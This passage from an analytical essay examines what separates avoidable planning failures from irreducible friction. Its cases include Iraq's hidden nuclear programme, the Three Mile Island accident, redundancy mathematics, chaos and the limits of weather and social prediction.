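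The formula shows why computing power matters, but it doesn't show that local knowledge can move, because the model assumes this at that point. The formula also concerns who has an incentive to invest, not whether a plan succeeds. The paper's retailing examples are better evidence on whether knowledge can move. In the 1980s a headquarters computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies told shop managers when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its shops to its head office by satellite in 1987, so that managers at head office could see sales of each product as they happened.

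These examples answer Hayek's point about statistics well, and they also weaken his point about speed. A database can keep a separate record for every sale in every shop, so nobody has to combine them. The reply works less well for knowledge that nobody has recorded. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that machines struggle with rare situations for which there is little data, and that people on the spot still pick up some cues better. Signals between Earth and Mars take minutes, so a rover has to make some decisions on its own. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such exceptions to account for a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

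Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that headquarters often has tacit knowledge too, for instance about marketing and supply chains. AI could pass this on to the local manager, who might then do without headquarters. The MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) argues that people add to general knowledge when they learn things for themselves, so this knowledge may shrink if AI agents make that effort seem pointless. That would leave less information for a planner who relies on collecting what others know.

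A planner may also lack knowledge because the people who have it don't want to share it. Hayek's examples include the arbitrageur, who makes a living from price differences that others have not noticed and so has a strong reason to keep quiet about them. A planner can try to infer what an arbitrageur knows from what he buys and sells. Otherwise the planner has to pay him for the information, persuade him to share it, or spy on him.

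### What only a trial can show

Sometimes nobody yet knows a fact the plan depends on. An engineer may have to run a pump to learn whether it leaks, and SpaceX learned things from its first launches that it had not learned on the ground. A smarter planner helps by making each trial more informative.

Suppose one of 1,024 connections is faulty, and a single test can show whether any chosen group contains the fault. Someone who tests the connections one at a time will need about 512 tests on average. Someone who tests half of them, then half of the remaining suspects, and so on, will always need exactly ten. Even a smarter planner can't guarantee an answer in fewer than ten, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities. If the planner has time for only five tests, he will still have 32 suspects when he has to act.

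A planner can avoid some tests by using published results, or by simulating the pump if he understands pumps well enough. But a simulation is only as good as the measurements and rules behind it, and some plans can be tested adequately only by carrying them out. A general can rehearse the march to the ridge but not the enemy's response to a surprise attack, since a rehearsal against the real enemy would end the surprise. Facts that appear only once the plan is under way count as friction.

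### Iraq's hidden nuclear programme

An opponent who hides a fact can also plant false evidence, so that even careful reasoning leads the planner to a false conclusion. Iraq did both in the 1980s. In 1976 it arranged to buy two nuclear reactors from France, and it later acquired large amounts of uranium ore concentrate, which it could have irradiated in the larger reactor, Osirak, to produce plutonium for weapons. On 7 June 1981, before Osirak began operating, eight Israeli F-16s bombed it. Western observers generally believed that Iraq's weapons effort was then mostly dormant for at least five or six years.

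Watts recounts that the Iraqis had concluded that reactors were too easy to bomb and had redesigned the whole programme. They gave up on plutonium and pursued enriched uranium in three ways at once, using calutrons (which separate uranium isotopes with large electromagnets), chemical enrichment and gas centrifuges. They deceived international inspectors, dispersed the work, kept its parts separate, bought equipment through middlemen and front companies, and built decoy facilities.

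When an American-led coalition went to war in January 1991 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, destroying this programme was an explicit aim of the air campaign. The target list of 16 January included only two nuclear sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By the end of February, as the war was ending, American intelligence listed eight and believed that bombing had destroyed five and damaged two, and that one still worked. International inspectors later found 39 nuclear facilities at 19 locations. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991) reported that the coalition never attacked one site, Furat, because it mistook the site for a general industrial plant.

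The coalition had also misjudged how close Iraq was to a nuclear weapon. Before the war, its intelligence services thought Iraq needed some years, possibly more than a decade. David Kay, who led three of the early inspections, later estimated that Iraq had been 18 to 24 months from a first crude device. The bombing stopped the work and damaged much of the programme, but did not destroy it entirely. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition forces, apparently still thought some time after the war that the bombing had eliminated it.

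Concealment seems to have been decisive. The coalition estimated that it had destroyed or damaged seven of the eight nuclear targets it knew about, so hitting known targets was not the main difficulty. If those eight targets were at eight different locations, the coalition had found only 42% of the 19 locations.

Poor inference made it easier for Iraq to hide its enrichment program. RMI's *Lessons from Iraq* (2017) reports that the American government assumed Saddam Hussein would not use calutrons because they were old and inefficient. He used them because they were readily available and Iraq could build them on a large scale without detection. A better analyst might have asked what a country would do after bombers destroyed its reactor, and then looked for signs of enrichment. Some of those signs were outside Iraq. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*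 (1991) lists foreign-made calutron parts, and machines for winding magnet coils, among the things that were unknown before the Gulf War. Somebody had sold them to Iraq, so investigators could have questioned people who knew at least some of the missing facts.

But the coalition could not have worked out 19 addresses by reasoning alone. Watts points out that even crews with laser-guided bombs have to know where to aim. Intrusive inspections, which Iraq accepted only after its defeat, were needed to show how much had survived. Better inference would mainly have helped the coalition decide what to search for.

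Watts calls this failure textbook Clausewitzian friction, and in Clausewitz's wide sense it was. Under the replay test, most of it counts as missing knowledge, because a planner who knew the sites could have bombed them. But any sites he had no means of finding in time count as friction. The target list grew from two to eight, which suggests that some sites were findable, even if the two lists were not compiled in quite the same way. A planner who started looking in August 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait, probably could not have found them all. One who started in 1981 would have had almost ten years to recruit informants and trace purchases. Even he would have faced some friction, since the Iraqis moved nuclear material and equipment again once the bombing began.

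## How small faults accumulate and how plans can absorb them

Even a planner who knew all 19 Iraqi locations would have needed aircraft that started, crews that found the right buildings and bombs that went off. Each of those steps usually works, but a plan with enough steps can still fail more often than not, because a single fault may ruin it.

### Chains of steps

Suppose a plan has n steps, all of them have to succeed, and each succeeds with probability p. The first two both succeed with probability p × p, the first three with probability p × p × p, and the whole plan with probability

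pⁿ.

If each step works 99% of the time, a plan of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. If each works 99.9% of the time, the plan succeeds about 90% of the time. (The same formula is a natural starting point for AI agents, which also have to get many steps right in a row.)

The formula assumes that faults are independent, that nobody repairs them and that the plan needs every step. Real plans often break these assumptions, and the effects can be large.

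Suppose faults are clustered rather than independent, with half of all crews getting 99.9% of steps right and the other half 98.1%. The average is still 99%, but 53% of the 100-step plans succeed instead of 37%. More plans succeed because the less reliable crews make most of the mistakes, and a second mistake does no further harm to a plan that has already failed. The same clustering makes a plan that relies on spares more likely to fail, as we will see.

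Repair makes a bigger difference. If somebody notices and corrects nine out of ten faults in time, a 99% step in effect becomes a 99.9% step, and the plan's success rate rises from 37% to 90%. Making some steps dispensable also helps. A 100-step plan that still works after any three steps fail will succeed 98% of the time, even if each step is only 99% reliable and nobody repairs anything.

### Three Mile Island

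Faults that are harmless on their own can also become dangerous in combination. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory around such combinations in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), after an accident at a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania.

The Three Mile Island accident began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. The main pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor core, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose in the cooling system around the core, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water poured out as steam.

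The control room instruments indicated that the valve had closed. According to Perrow, the indicator showed only whether the controls had sent the valve a signal, not whether the valve had moved. No instrument measured the water level around the core, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the system's pressure. Because that level was high, they thought the core was under water.

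They then made the accident much worse. The coolant pumps were vibrating because the pressure was so low, so the operators turned them off. They also cut back the flow of emergency cooling water because it seemed likely to fill the pressuriser completely, which can damage the system. The water level around the core dropped, and the core overheated and partly melted.

Perrow adds several smaller faults. A leaky valve elsewhere in the plant had probably started the trouble. Workers had left two other valves closed after a routine test. So many alarms went off that the operators had to silence some of them, and at one point the computer's printout was an hour and a half behind events.

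Perrow calls this a "normal accident" because it results from the way the system works and is bound to happen eventually, not because such accidents are frequent. The faults were each ordinary, and the damage came from how they interacted. As Perrow puts it, "minus two plus minus two can equal minus five thousand". Training cannot cover all the combinations, because the plant had one or two thousand valves, and even 1,000 valves form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

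Interactions are most dangerous under tight coupling, when one step follows another so closely that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, while those in some other firms' designs took 15 or 30. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow contrasts a dam, where nobody can isolate a failed part from the rest, with a university, which is complicated but can find a substitute for an absent teacher.

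Perrow's own evidence casts doubt on his further claim that the accident was not preventable. In September 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor escaped damage because it was running at only about 9% of capacity and the operators soon found the open valve. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, then wrote a memo proposing a warning to every plant with this equipment. Colleagues passed the memo around for months, and the company sent out the warning only after Three Mile Island.

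In the replay, operators who had read that memo would probably have kept the water flowing. The stuck valve was friction, but the decision that did most of the damage seems to have come from missing knowledge.

Perrow answers that warnings stand out only in retrospect. Utilities sent the NRC about 2,000 reports of significant events a year, and the operators would also have needed to recognise which type of accident they were in. Some months later, the new instructions proved dangerous at another plant and had to be changed back to something closer to the old ones. This is a good defence of the people involved, but it doesn't show that the warning was unobtainable, only that it was hard to pick out and apply.

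In 1981 Perrow expected another sixteen or so serious accidents or near accidents in American nuclear plants within five years. The NRC still lists Three Mile Island as the most serious accident at a US commercial plant. This is an imperfect test of Perrow's forecast because his sixteen included near accidents. But the NRC also lists many changes that followed the accident, including better instruments, new operator training and at least two resident inspectors at every plant, and at least some of them probably helped.

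### High-reliability organisations and Leveson's criticism

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to do much better than Perrow's theory suggests. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts describe American aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a short, moving deck. Almost the entire crew changes about every forty months.

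Their best example is the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft. Four engines control the cables, and a separate team has to set each engine by hand for the weight of the incoming aircraft. If the setting is too high, the gear can pull off the aircraft's tailhook, and if it is too low, the aircraft may roll off the deck. As many as a dozen people around the ship listen to the settings and speak up if something is wrong.

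By April 1987, aircraft had landed on the carrier *Enterprise* 250,000 times, which took about a million settings, and there was no record of an aircraft being lost to a wrong one. Rochlin and colleagues estimate from the recollections of experienced crew that the fleet makes about one serious error per million settings. By the chain formula, a ship with that error rate has a 37% chance of getting through a million settings without a serious error. So the *Enterprise*'s record is impressive, but it isn't evidence that the ship had found a way to eliminate errors.

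Naval flying as a whole has become much safer. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. These totals are not adjusted for how much the navy flew, and better aircraft and flight decks must account for some of the improvement.

The engineer Nancy Leveson thinks both sides misdescribe the systems they study. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out that Perrow puts aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining ranks fairly low on his chart but has always been very dangerous. Perrow conceded that he might have judged some systems' coupling by how often they had accidents, which would make his argument circular.

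They are equally critical of the Berkeley group. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers kept it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and enough space between aircraft for controllers to correct mistakes. A carrier in peacetime can usually delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere. The Berkeley researchers also chose organisations with good safety records, so they couldn't show that the practices they saw caused those records. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original studies covered subunits, such as a carrier's flight operations, which may not be typical of the whole organisation.

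Leveson and colleagues also object that accidents can happen without any part failing. As the Mars Polar Lander descended in 1999, its landing legs unfolded and produced a brief false signal, as engineers expected. Following its specification, the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines, and the lander crashed. More reliable parts would not have saved it, but a designer who had considered the legs and the software together might have. So an accident caused by interaction is not necessarily friction, because when people already know how each part behaves, a better reasoner may be able to work out how the parts will behave together.

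The dispute is largely about whether complexity and tight coupling come with the task or with the design. Perrow mostly classifies whole industries, and therefore recommends giving up some of the most dangerous ones. Leveson and colleagues say that engineers usually have a choice, though a looser design may be less efficient. They seem to be right, since reactors that do the same job can give their operators either two minutes or thirty to respond. But their argument is of little help to someone who has to carry out a plan with an existing tightly coupled system.

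People disagree less than they seem to about whether accidents are inevitable, because an accident can be likely across an industry even when each plant is highly reliable. If each of 100 plants has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident every year, the chance of at least one among them in 50 years is 39%.

### Spare units

A planner who cannot tell which part will fail can still bring more parts than the plan needs. Suppose a convoy sets out with n lorries and needs k to arrive, and each arrives independently with probability p.

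Take any particular group of i lorries. The chance that exactly these arrive, and the other n − i break down, is pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. The number of such groups is C(n, i) = n!/(i!(n − i)!). Only one group can turn out to be the set that arrived, so we can add their probabilities together. The convoy succeeds if i is anything from k to n, which gives

P(at least k arrive) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n.

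If the convoy needs five lorries and each has a 90% chance of arriving, sending exactly five works only 59% of the time. Sending a sixth raises the chance that at least five arrive to 89%, and a seventh raises it to 97%. The same arithmetic applies to any fleet with a minimum size, such as the helicopters of Operation Eagle Claw, the failed American attempt in 1980 to rescue hostages from Iran.

### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

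A broken-down lorry is easy to spot, but a wrong answer from a computer may look just like a right one. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, dealt with this by having several copies do the same work and taking a majority vote. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he had guessed that reliable computation with unreliable parts must be possible, because animal brains carry out long computations with noisy parts.

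Suppose three copies each give a wrong answer with probability η. The majority is wrong if exactly two are wrong, which has probability 3η²(1 − η), or if all three are, which has probability η³. Together that makes 3η² − 2η³. The device that counts the votes can also fail, with probability ε, and then it reports the opposite of the majority. The final answer is wrong if the device fails on a right majority or works on a wrong one, so the error rate after the vote is

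ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If the voting device fails 1% of the time and the three inputs are each wrong 10% of the time, the result is wrong 3.7% of the time. Voting again on three such results lowers the error rate to 1.4%, and a third round lowers it to 1.1%. After that the rate settles just above 1%, because the answer can't be more reliable than the last device that handles it. But if the device fails one-sixth of the time or more, voting makes good inputs worse, and after many rounds the answer is no better than a coin toss.

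A real machine has to compute something between votes, which adds new errors. Von Neumann's first general method works only if each part fails less than 0.73% of the time, and it roughly triples the number of parts for every step of the computation. For 160 steps, it would multiply the number of parts by about 2 × 10⁷⁶.

Von Neumann therefore proposed replacing each wire with a bundle of wires. A bundle counts as "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are active and as "no" if at most 7% are, and the machine cleans up the signal after each operation so that errors do not build up. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3% of operations, one of 5,000 in about six in a million, and one of 10,000 in about three in ten billion. Because no single device gives the answer, the last device no longer limits the machine's reliability. However, he calculated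 that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, which he considered impractical with the technology of 1952.

Where the votes take place also matters. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), who analysed triple redundancy in computers, note that engineers can triplicate a whole computer or something as small as an adder. Suppose a computer has ten parts in a row, each 98% reliable, so that it works 82% of the time. Three such computers with one perfect vote at the end work 91% of the time. Three copies of every part, with a perfect vote after each, raise this to almost 99%, because each vote removes errors before they can combine. But if every voting device also fails 2% of the time, voting after each part brings the success rate back down to about 81%. A single vote at the end is then better, since frequent checks help only when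 they are more reliable than the work they check.

### Slack, checking and delegated initiative

Clausewitz's traveller lost time to one small trouble after another. Delays like his add up, so a planner can set aside time for them without knowing where they will occur. Suppose each of 100 steps has a 10% chance of causing a one-hour delay, independently of the rest. The average total delay is ten hours, and a planner who allows exactly ten will be late 42% of the time. Allowing 15 hours cuts this to 4%, and allowing 20 cuts it to less than 0.1%.

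Large plans need proportionally less slack, because good and bad luck cancel out more completely over many steps. With 10,000 such steps, the average total delay is 1,000 hours, and allowing 1,050 keeps the risk of lateness to about 5%. That adds only 5% to the average, compared with the 50% that the smaller plan needed. The same reasoning applies to fuel, food, ammunition and people. Rochlin and colleagues describe carrier units that normally work below capacity so that they can take over the tasks of a unit that fails.

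Time also makes repair possible, but someone has to notice the fault and be able to correct it before it spreads. Two inspectors who each catch 90% of faults will together catch 99% if their misses are independent. At Three Mile Island, a second inspector who relied on the same indicator light would have added almost nothing.

Mission command, which Moltke helped to write into the Prussian regulations of 1869, leaves the method to subordinates, so they can deal with faults that are not on any inspector's list. Suppose a plan has ten steps that must all work, and each works 90% of the time if the troops do exactly what headquarters expected. The plan then succeeds 35% of the time. If the officer on the spot can find another way 80% of the time when a step fails, each step succeeds 98% of the time and the whole plan succeeds 82% of the time.

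Leaving the details of a plan to subordinates requires capable officers. In the First World War the German army lost many of its trained officers and replaced them with undertrained reservists, and commanders went back to issuing detailed orders.

Letting officers use their own judgment also requires that one officer's solution doesn't become another's problem. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck may suspend flight operations without asking permission. Leveson and colleagues point out that this works because the sailor can only stop things, and stopping is almost always safe there. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. They lacked information about the rest of the system, and more freedom to use their own judgment would not have supplied it. A complex, tightly coupled system is therefore hard to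 run, because people on the spot need to act quickly and somebody also needs to coordinate them.

### Common causes, cost and secrecy

Most of these calculations assume that faults are independent. They can be badly wrong when there is common-cause failure, in which one event disables several parts meant to back each other up. Suppose a hospital has two generators that each fail to start 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But if one failure in ten comes from something that stops both, such as contaminated fuel, both fail about 1 time in 1,000. Adding a third generator on the same fuel supply would hardly reduce the risk of losing all power from the generators.

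*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines after leaving Miami in the 1980s. Mechanics had installed new oil plugs on every engine without the rings that seal them. Aircraft carriers guard against this sort of mistake by having separate teams set the arresting-gear engines in separate compartments, although a wrong order from the tower could still mislead every team.

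Slack is just as vulnerable when one cause can delay many steps. If there is a 10% chance of a storm that delays each of 100 steps by an hour, the average delay is still ten hours. But allowing 15 or 20 hours of slack makes no difference to whether the plan finishes on time, because the delay will be either zero or 100 hours.

Once a planner has provided for independent faults, most of the remaining failures may come from shared causes. People can often discover a shared cause beforehand, so these failures may be due more to missing knowledge than to friction. Somebody could have tested the fuel or checked the mechanics' work. Planners who already have plenty of spares may therefore gain more from looking for what the spares have in common than from adding another spare.

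Safety measures can themselves cause accidents. Dulac and colleagues describe the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where part of the core melted in 1966 after a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant. Leveson and colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and prefer to remove the hazard or simplify the design. Slack also has less obvious drawbacks. Perrow remarks that loose coupling weakens warnings, and loose connections between organisations partly explain why the lesson of Davis-Besse did not reach Three Mile Island.

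In *Clausewitz in Space*, Carlson and Gurantz (2022) argue that military attempts to reduce friction often replace one form of it with another. Spare aircraft on a carrier make up for breakdowns and losses, but they also crowd the deck and make it more dangerous to move anything. A satellite that dodges debris uses fuel it may need later.

For a secret operation, every spare also increases the chance of discovery. Suppose that each lorry in the convoy has a 3% chance of giving the operation away, whether or not it breaks down, and that discovery ruins the plan:

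| Lorries sent | At least five arrive | Nobody notices | Plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 86% | 51% |
| 6 | 89% | 83% | 74% |
| 7 | 97% | 81% | 79% |
| 8 | 99.5% | 78% | 78% |

The plan is most likely to succeed with seven lorries. An eighth would prevent a few failures caused by breakdowns but add slightly more caused by discovery. If each lorry instead had a 10% chance of being discovered, the best number would be six, and the plan would succeed less than half the time.

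### Unforeseeable faults and known rates

If one lorry in ten breaks down, a convoy that needs five lorries and sends only five will fail 41% of the time. If secrecy doesn't matter and spares are available, a planner who knows the breakdown rate will send seven and fail less than 3% of the time. Most of the failures therefore disappear in the replay. They came from a planning error or from not knowing the breakdown rate, even though each one looks like pure friction because nobody could have predicted that a particular lorry would break down that day.

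Planners can therefore allow for faults in the aggregate even when they can't foresee individual ones. Sometimes they don't even need a list of causes. Dulac and colleagues note that shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. To decide how many spares to bring or how much time to allow, though, a planner needs at least a rough idea of how often things go wrong and whether they go wrong together. Records of similar attempts can supply this, but someone trying something for the first time may have to guess.

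## Chance and the limits of prediction

A planner can use a breakdown rate to decide how many lorries to send, but not to predict which of them will break down. A mechanic could sometimes find that out by inspecting each one. Other events depend on differences too small for any inspection to detect, so the planner has to treat their outcomes as chance.

### Small causes with large effects

In *Chance*, the mathematician Poincaré (1908) illustrated the limits of prediction with a cone balanced on its point. The cone will fall, but a breath of air or a tiny defect in its shape determines which way. Even a person who knew every law of nature would know the cone's starting position only approximately. A nearly correct starting point usually gives a nearly correct forecast, but for the cone the forecast may be completely wrong.

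Scientists now call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions. They call a system chaotic if it follows fixed rules but small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Poincaré thought the weather worked this way. Meteorologists could see that a cyclone would form, but a difference of a tenth of a degree in one place would determine where, and their observations were not that precise.

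Poincaré described two other kinds of chance. In the first, many small causes act together, as when shuffling puts a pack of cards in an unpredictable order. In the second kind, unrelated events coincide. For example, a slater on a roof may drop a tile that kills a man walking to work. People who knew the two men could have predicted what each would do that morning, but nobody had reason to think about them together. Poincaré suspected that most cases like this reduce to the other two kinds, since the man would have lived if he had passed a moment later.

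Small differences don't always grow. When a hot body touches a cold one, their temperatures converge, and eventually no thermometer can show which was hotter. Averages can also be predictable when single cases are not. A life insurance company doesn't know when any one client will die, but it can predict the death rate among its clients well enough to pay dividends.

Beyerchen uses Poincaré's essay to interpret Clausewitz, who wrote that a theory of war must keep its balance between popular passion, chance and government policy, like an object suspended between three magnets. A real pendulum released over three equally strong magnets follows a long, irregular path. Nobody can make it repeat that path, because nobody can release it twice from exactly the same place. Beyerchen claims only that Clausewitz saw war as a system of this kind, not that he anticipated chaos theory. On this reading,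 the proverbial horseshoe nail is a problem because nobody can calculate beforehand which nail on which shoe will matter. Watts takes a similar view and includes chance in all three of his final sources of friction.

This seems a good reading of Clausewitz, but it doesn't show how far ahead a commander can predict. Most late messengers change nothing, and an army has reserves and drill partly to absorb small mishaps. Beyerchen himself allows that some effects in war are roughly proportional to their causes. We would need to know how fast errors grow to say when prediction fails, and nobody has measured that for a battle.

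### The prediction horizon

Suppose an error has size e₀ at the start and grows at a constant rate λ. After time t its size is e₀ × exp(λt). If the planner can tolerate an error of size Δ, the forecast stays useful until the error reaches Δ, which happens at time

T = ln(Δ/e₀)/λ.

The prediction horizon, T, grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so each tenfold improvement in precision extends it by the same amount of time, ln(10)/λ.

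Errors that don't grow exponentially are much easier to manage. Poincaré gives the example of the minor planets, where an error of a thousandth of a second of arc in the daily motion makes the forecast wrong by one second of arc after three years and by one degree after ten thousand. Because the error grows in proportion to time, measuring the motion 1,000 times more precisely keeps the forecast equally accurate for 1,000 times as long.

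Heninger (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, calculated the prediction horizon for a simplified game of pinball. Three disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand at the corners of a triangle, with gaps L of at least 5 cm between them. The board is flat and frictionless, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Imagine two balls on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart, that hit the same disk. The disk is curved, so they meet its surface at angles that differ by at least d/R. Reflection doubles this difference, and the balls leave in directions at least 2d/R apart. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are separated by at least

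L × 2d/R = (2L/R) × d = 5d.

So each bounce multiplies the error by five or more. If the error starts at the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ m, it grows by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, in 12 bounces, and reaches 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball would hit a disk in the centre, the other would miss it. (The error reaches the disk's full width of 4 cm a fraction of a bounce later.)

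A player who can measure the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Measuring 1,000 times more precisely adds only about four more, since ln(1,000)/ln(5) is 4.3. Another thousandfold improvement adds about four more and requires measuring at the scale of atoms.

Heninger argues that nobody could predict further even in principle, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely a position and a speed can both be fixed. This limit looks too strict. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, the principle alone would allow a forecast of about 22 bounces, though the jostling of atoms on the surfaces would probably spoil it well before then. The difference hardly matters for the argument, because a limit ten million times finer adds only ten bounces.

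### Weather beyond two weeks

Scientists have studied the limits of prediction more closely for weather than for almost anything else. They usually put the limit for weather at two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, whose early computer model had errors that doubled every five days.

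In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a stronger reason for a limit on prediction. In the atmosphere, small errors may grow faster than large ones. Suppose an error takes four days to spread from weather patterns 500 km across to patterns 1,000 km across, two days to get from 250 km to 500 km, one day from 125 km to 250 km, and so on. However small the patterns it starts in, the total is less than 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 8 days. Better measurement would always extend the forecast a little if errors grew at a constant rate, but here the gain eventually shrinks to almost nothing. Specialists call this the "real" butterfly effect.

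Later physics-based studies, which Vonich and Hakim summarise, changed the limit only modestly. One found that cutting today's measurement errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Others, which compared nearly identical runs of detailed models, put the limit at about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them. Averaging many forecasts extends it to about 23 days. Actual forecasts fall short of these limits. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) says specific weather can be forecast accurately between one and two weeks ahead, while *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) estimates that information about the atmosphere's starting state fades within roughly two to three weeks.

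Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model. They ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. For 732 starting times in 2020, the error at ten days fell by 86% on average. When they fitted a smaller set of forecasts over 32 days, the forecasts stayed useful by the customary standard for 27.5 days and kept some skill until day 33. The adjustments were no larger than the usual errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere.

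Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because Vonich and Hakim used the outcome to choose the starting conditions. Doing this would invalidate a replay of a failed plan, but they want to know whether any starting conditions exist from which a month's weather can be predicted. If their adjustments brought the model closer to the true state of the atmosphere, a forecaster with good enough instruments might have found them in advance.

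Their own checks make that doubtful. The adjusted starting conditions reduced GraphCast's error at four days by 62%, but reduced that of a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21%. Much of the adjustment apparently compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted the model separately for each forecast and left the starting conditions alone. The error over ten days fell by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got from adjusting the starting conditions. Someone who already knows the actual weather can evidently bring a forecast close to it by changing either the model or the starting conditions.

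The researchers then accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it improved Pangu-Weather's forecast too. GraphCast's gain from the new starting conditions fell from 79% to 31%, but Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%, so part of the correction may well be real. The researchers now say they are less certain that their 30-day forecasts are evidence of a longer natural limit, because of possible overfitting.

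AI weather models are also awkward instruments for this test, because they lack the rapid growth of small errors that is supposed to set the limit. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared four recent models that produce ranges of possible forecasts. In all four, errors spread from small weather patterns to large ones, but the models struggled to reproduce the fast early growth at small scales. (They used a single starting date, in June 2021.)

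Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, think the forecasting models miss the butterfly effect because their training data leave out small, fast processes. They also think this makes the forecasts better, because a model can still learn how these processes usually affect the large patterns without picking up the errors that grow so quickly in them. They tested this in a simple artificial atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Models trained on the full data reproduced the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of models trained only on the slow variables at long intervals.

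Pangu-Weather, which has versions with different time steps, behaves similarly. The version with 24-hour steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the version with one-hour steps for only 2.0 days. But small errors in the one-hour version grow much more like those in physics-based models. Its shorter range may come partly from having to run 24 times as often, since each run adds its own error.

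Vonich and Hakim draw the opposite conclusion from the missing butterfly effect. They compared their forecasts with real weather rather than another run of the same model, so if the skill is genuine, small errors may affect large weather patterns less than Lorenz thought. That inference was reasonable in their first paper, but the doubts about overfitting in their second weaken it. The best current estimate of the limit on weather prediction still seems to be two to three weeks.

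The dispute makes no difference to a general who has to decide today whether the ground will be dry in four weeks. Nobody can give him the right starting conditions before the weather has happened, so his uncertainty is irreducible and any failure it causes is friction. But people have often been too quick to call an uncertainty irreducible for everyone. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that forecasting the weather from past data would take about 10³⁰ years of records, whereas the AI models learned from about forty years of them.

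The rate at which forecast errors grow is more informative than the label "irreducible." Vonich and Hakim compared runs of the weather model GraphCast that began almost identically and found that the differences doubled about once a day. At that rate, measuring the atmosphere ten times more accurately would extend the forecast by 3.3 days. A general can then judge whether three more days are worth the price of the instruments, without settling whether the uncertainty is irreducible in principle.

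### Predicting people

No comparable growth rate exists for human affairs, so researchers have tested how accurate the best available predictions are. In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how widely posts would spread on Twitter. Even with a great deal of information about the users, the content and the success of earlier posts, their best models explained less than half of the variation.

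That result could mean either that the models were poor or that the spread of a post is partly luck. To distinguish between these explanations, they simulated posts spreading through an artificial network they knew everything about. Predictions there could be much more accurate, but only if the posts were all alike and the forecaster knew their quality perfectly. A little uncertainty about quality, or slight differences between posts, considerably reduced the accuracy that was possible. They concluded that, in realistic conditions, predictions could not be much more accurate than those their models had made.

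The ceiling depends on how the simulation makes posts spread, so it is less certain than the pinball calculation. It also applies to single posts. An advertiser who sends out a thousand can do well without knowing which will succeed, just as the insurance manager can.

*Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest in which 160 teams used thousands of facts about several thousand families to predict six outcomes, such as a child's school grades. Even the best predictions were not very accurate, and they were only slightly better than those of a simple model with four variables.

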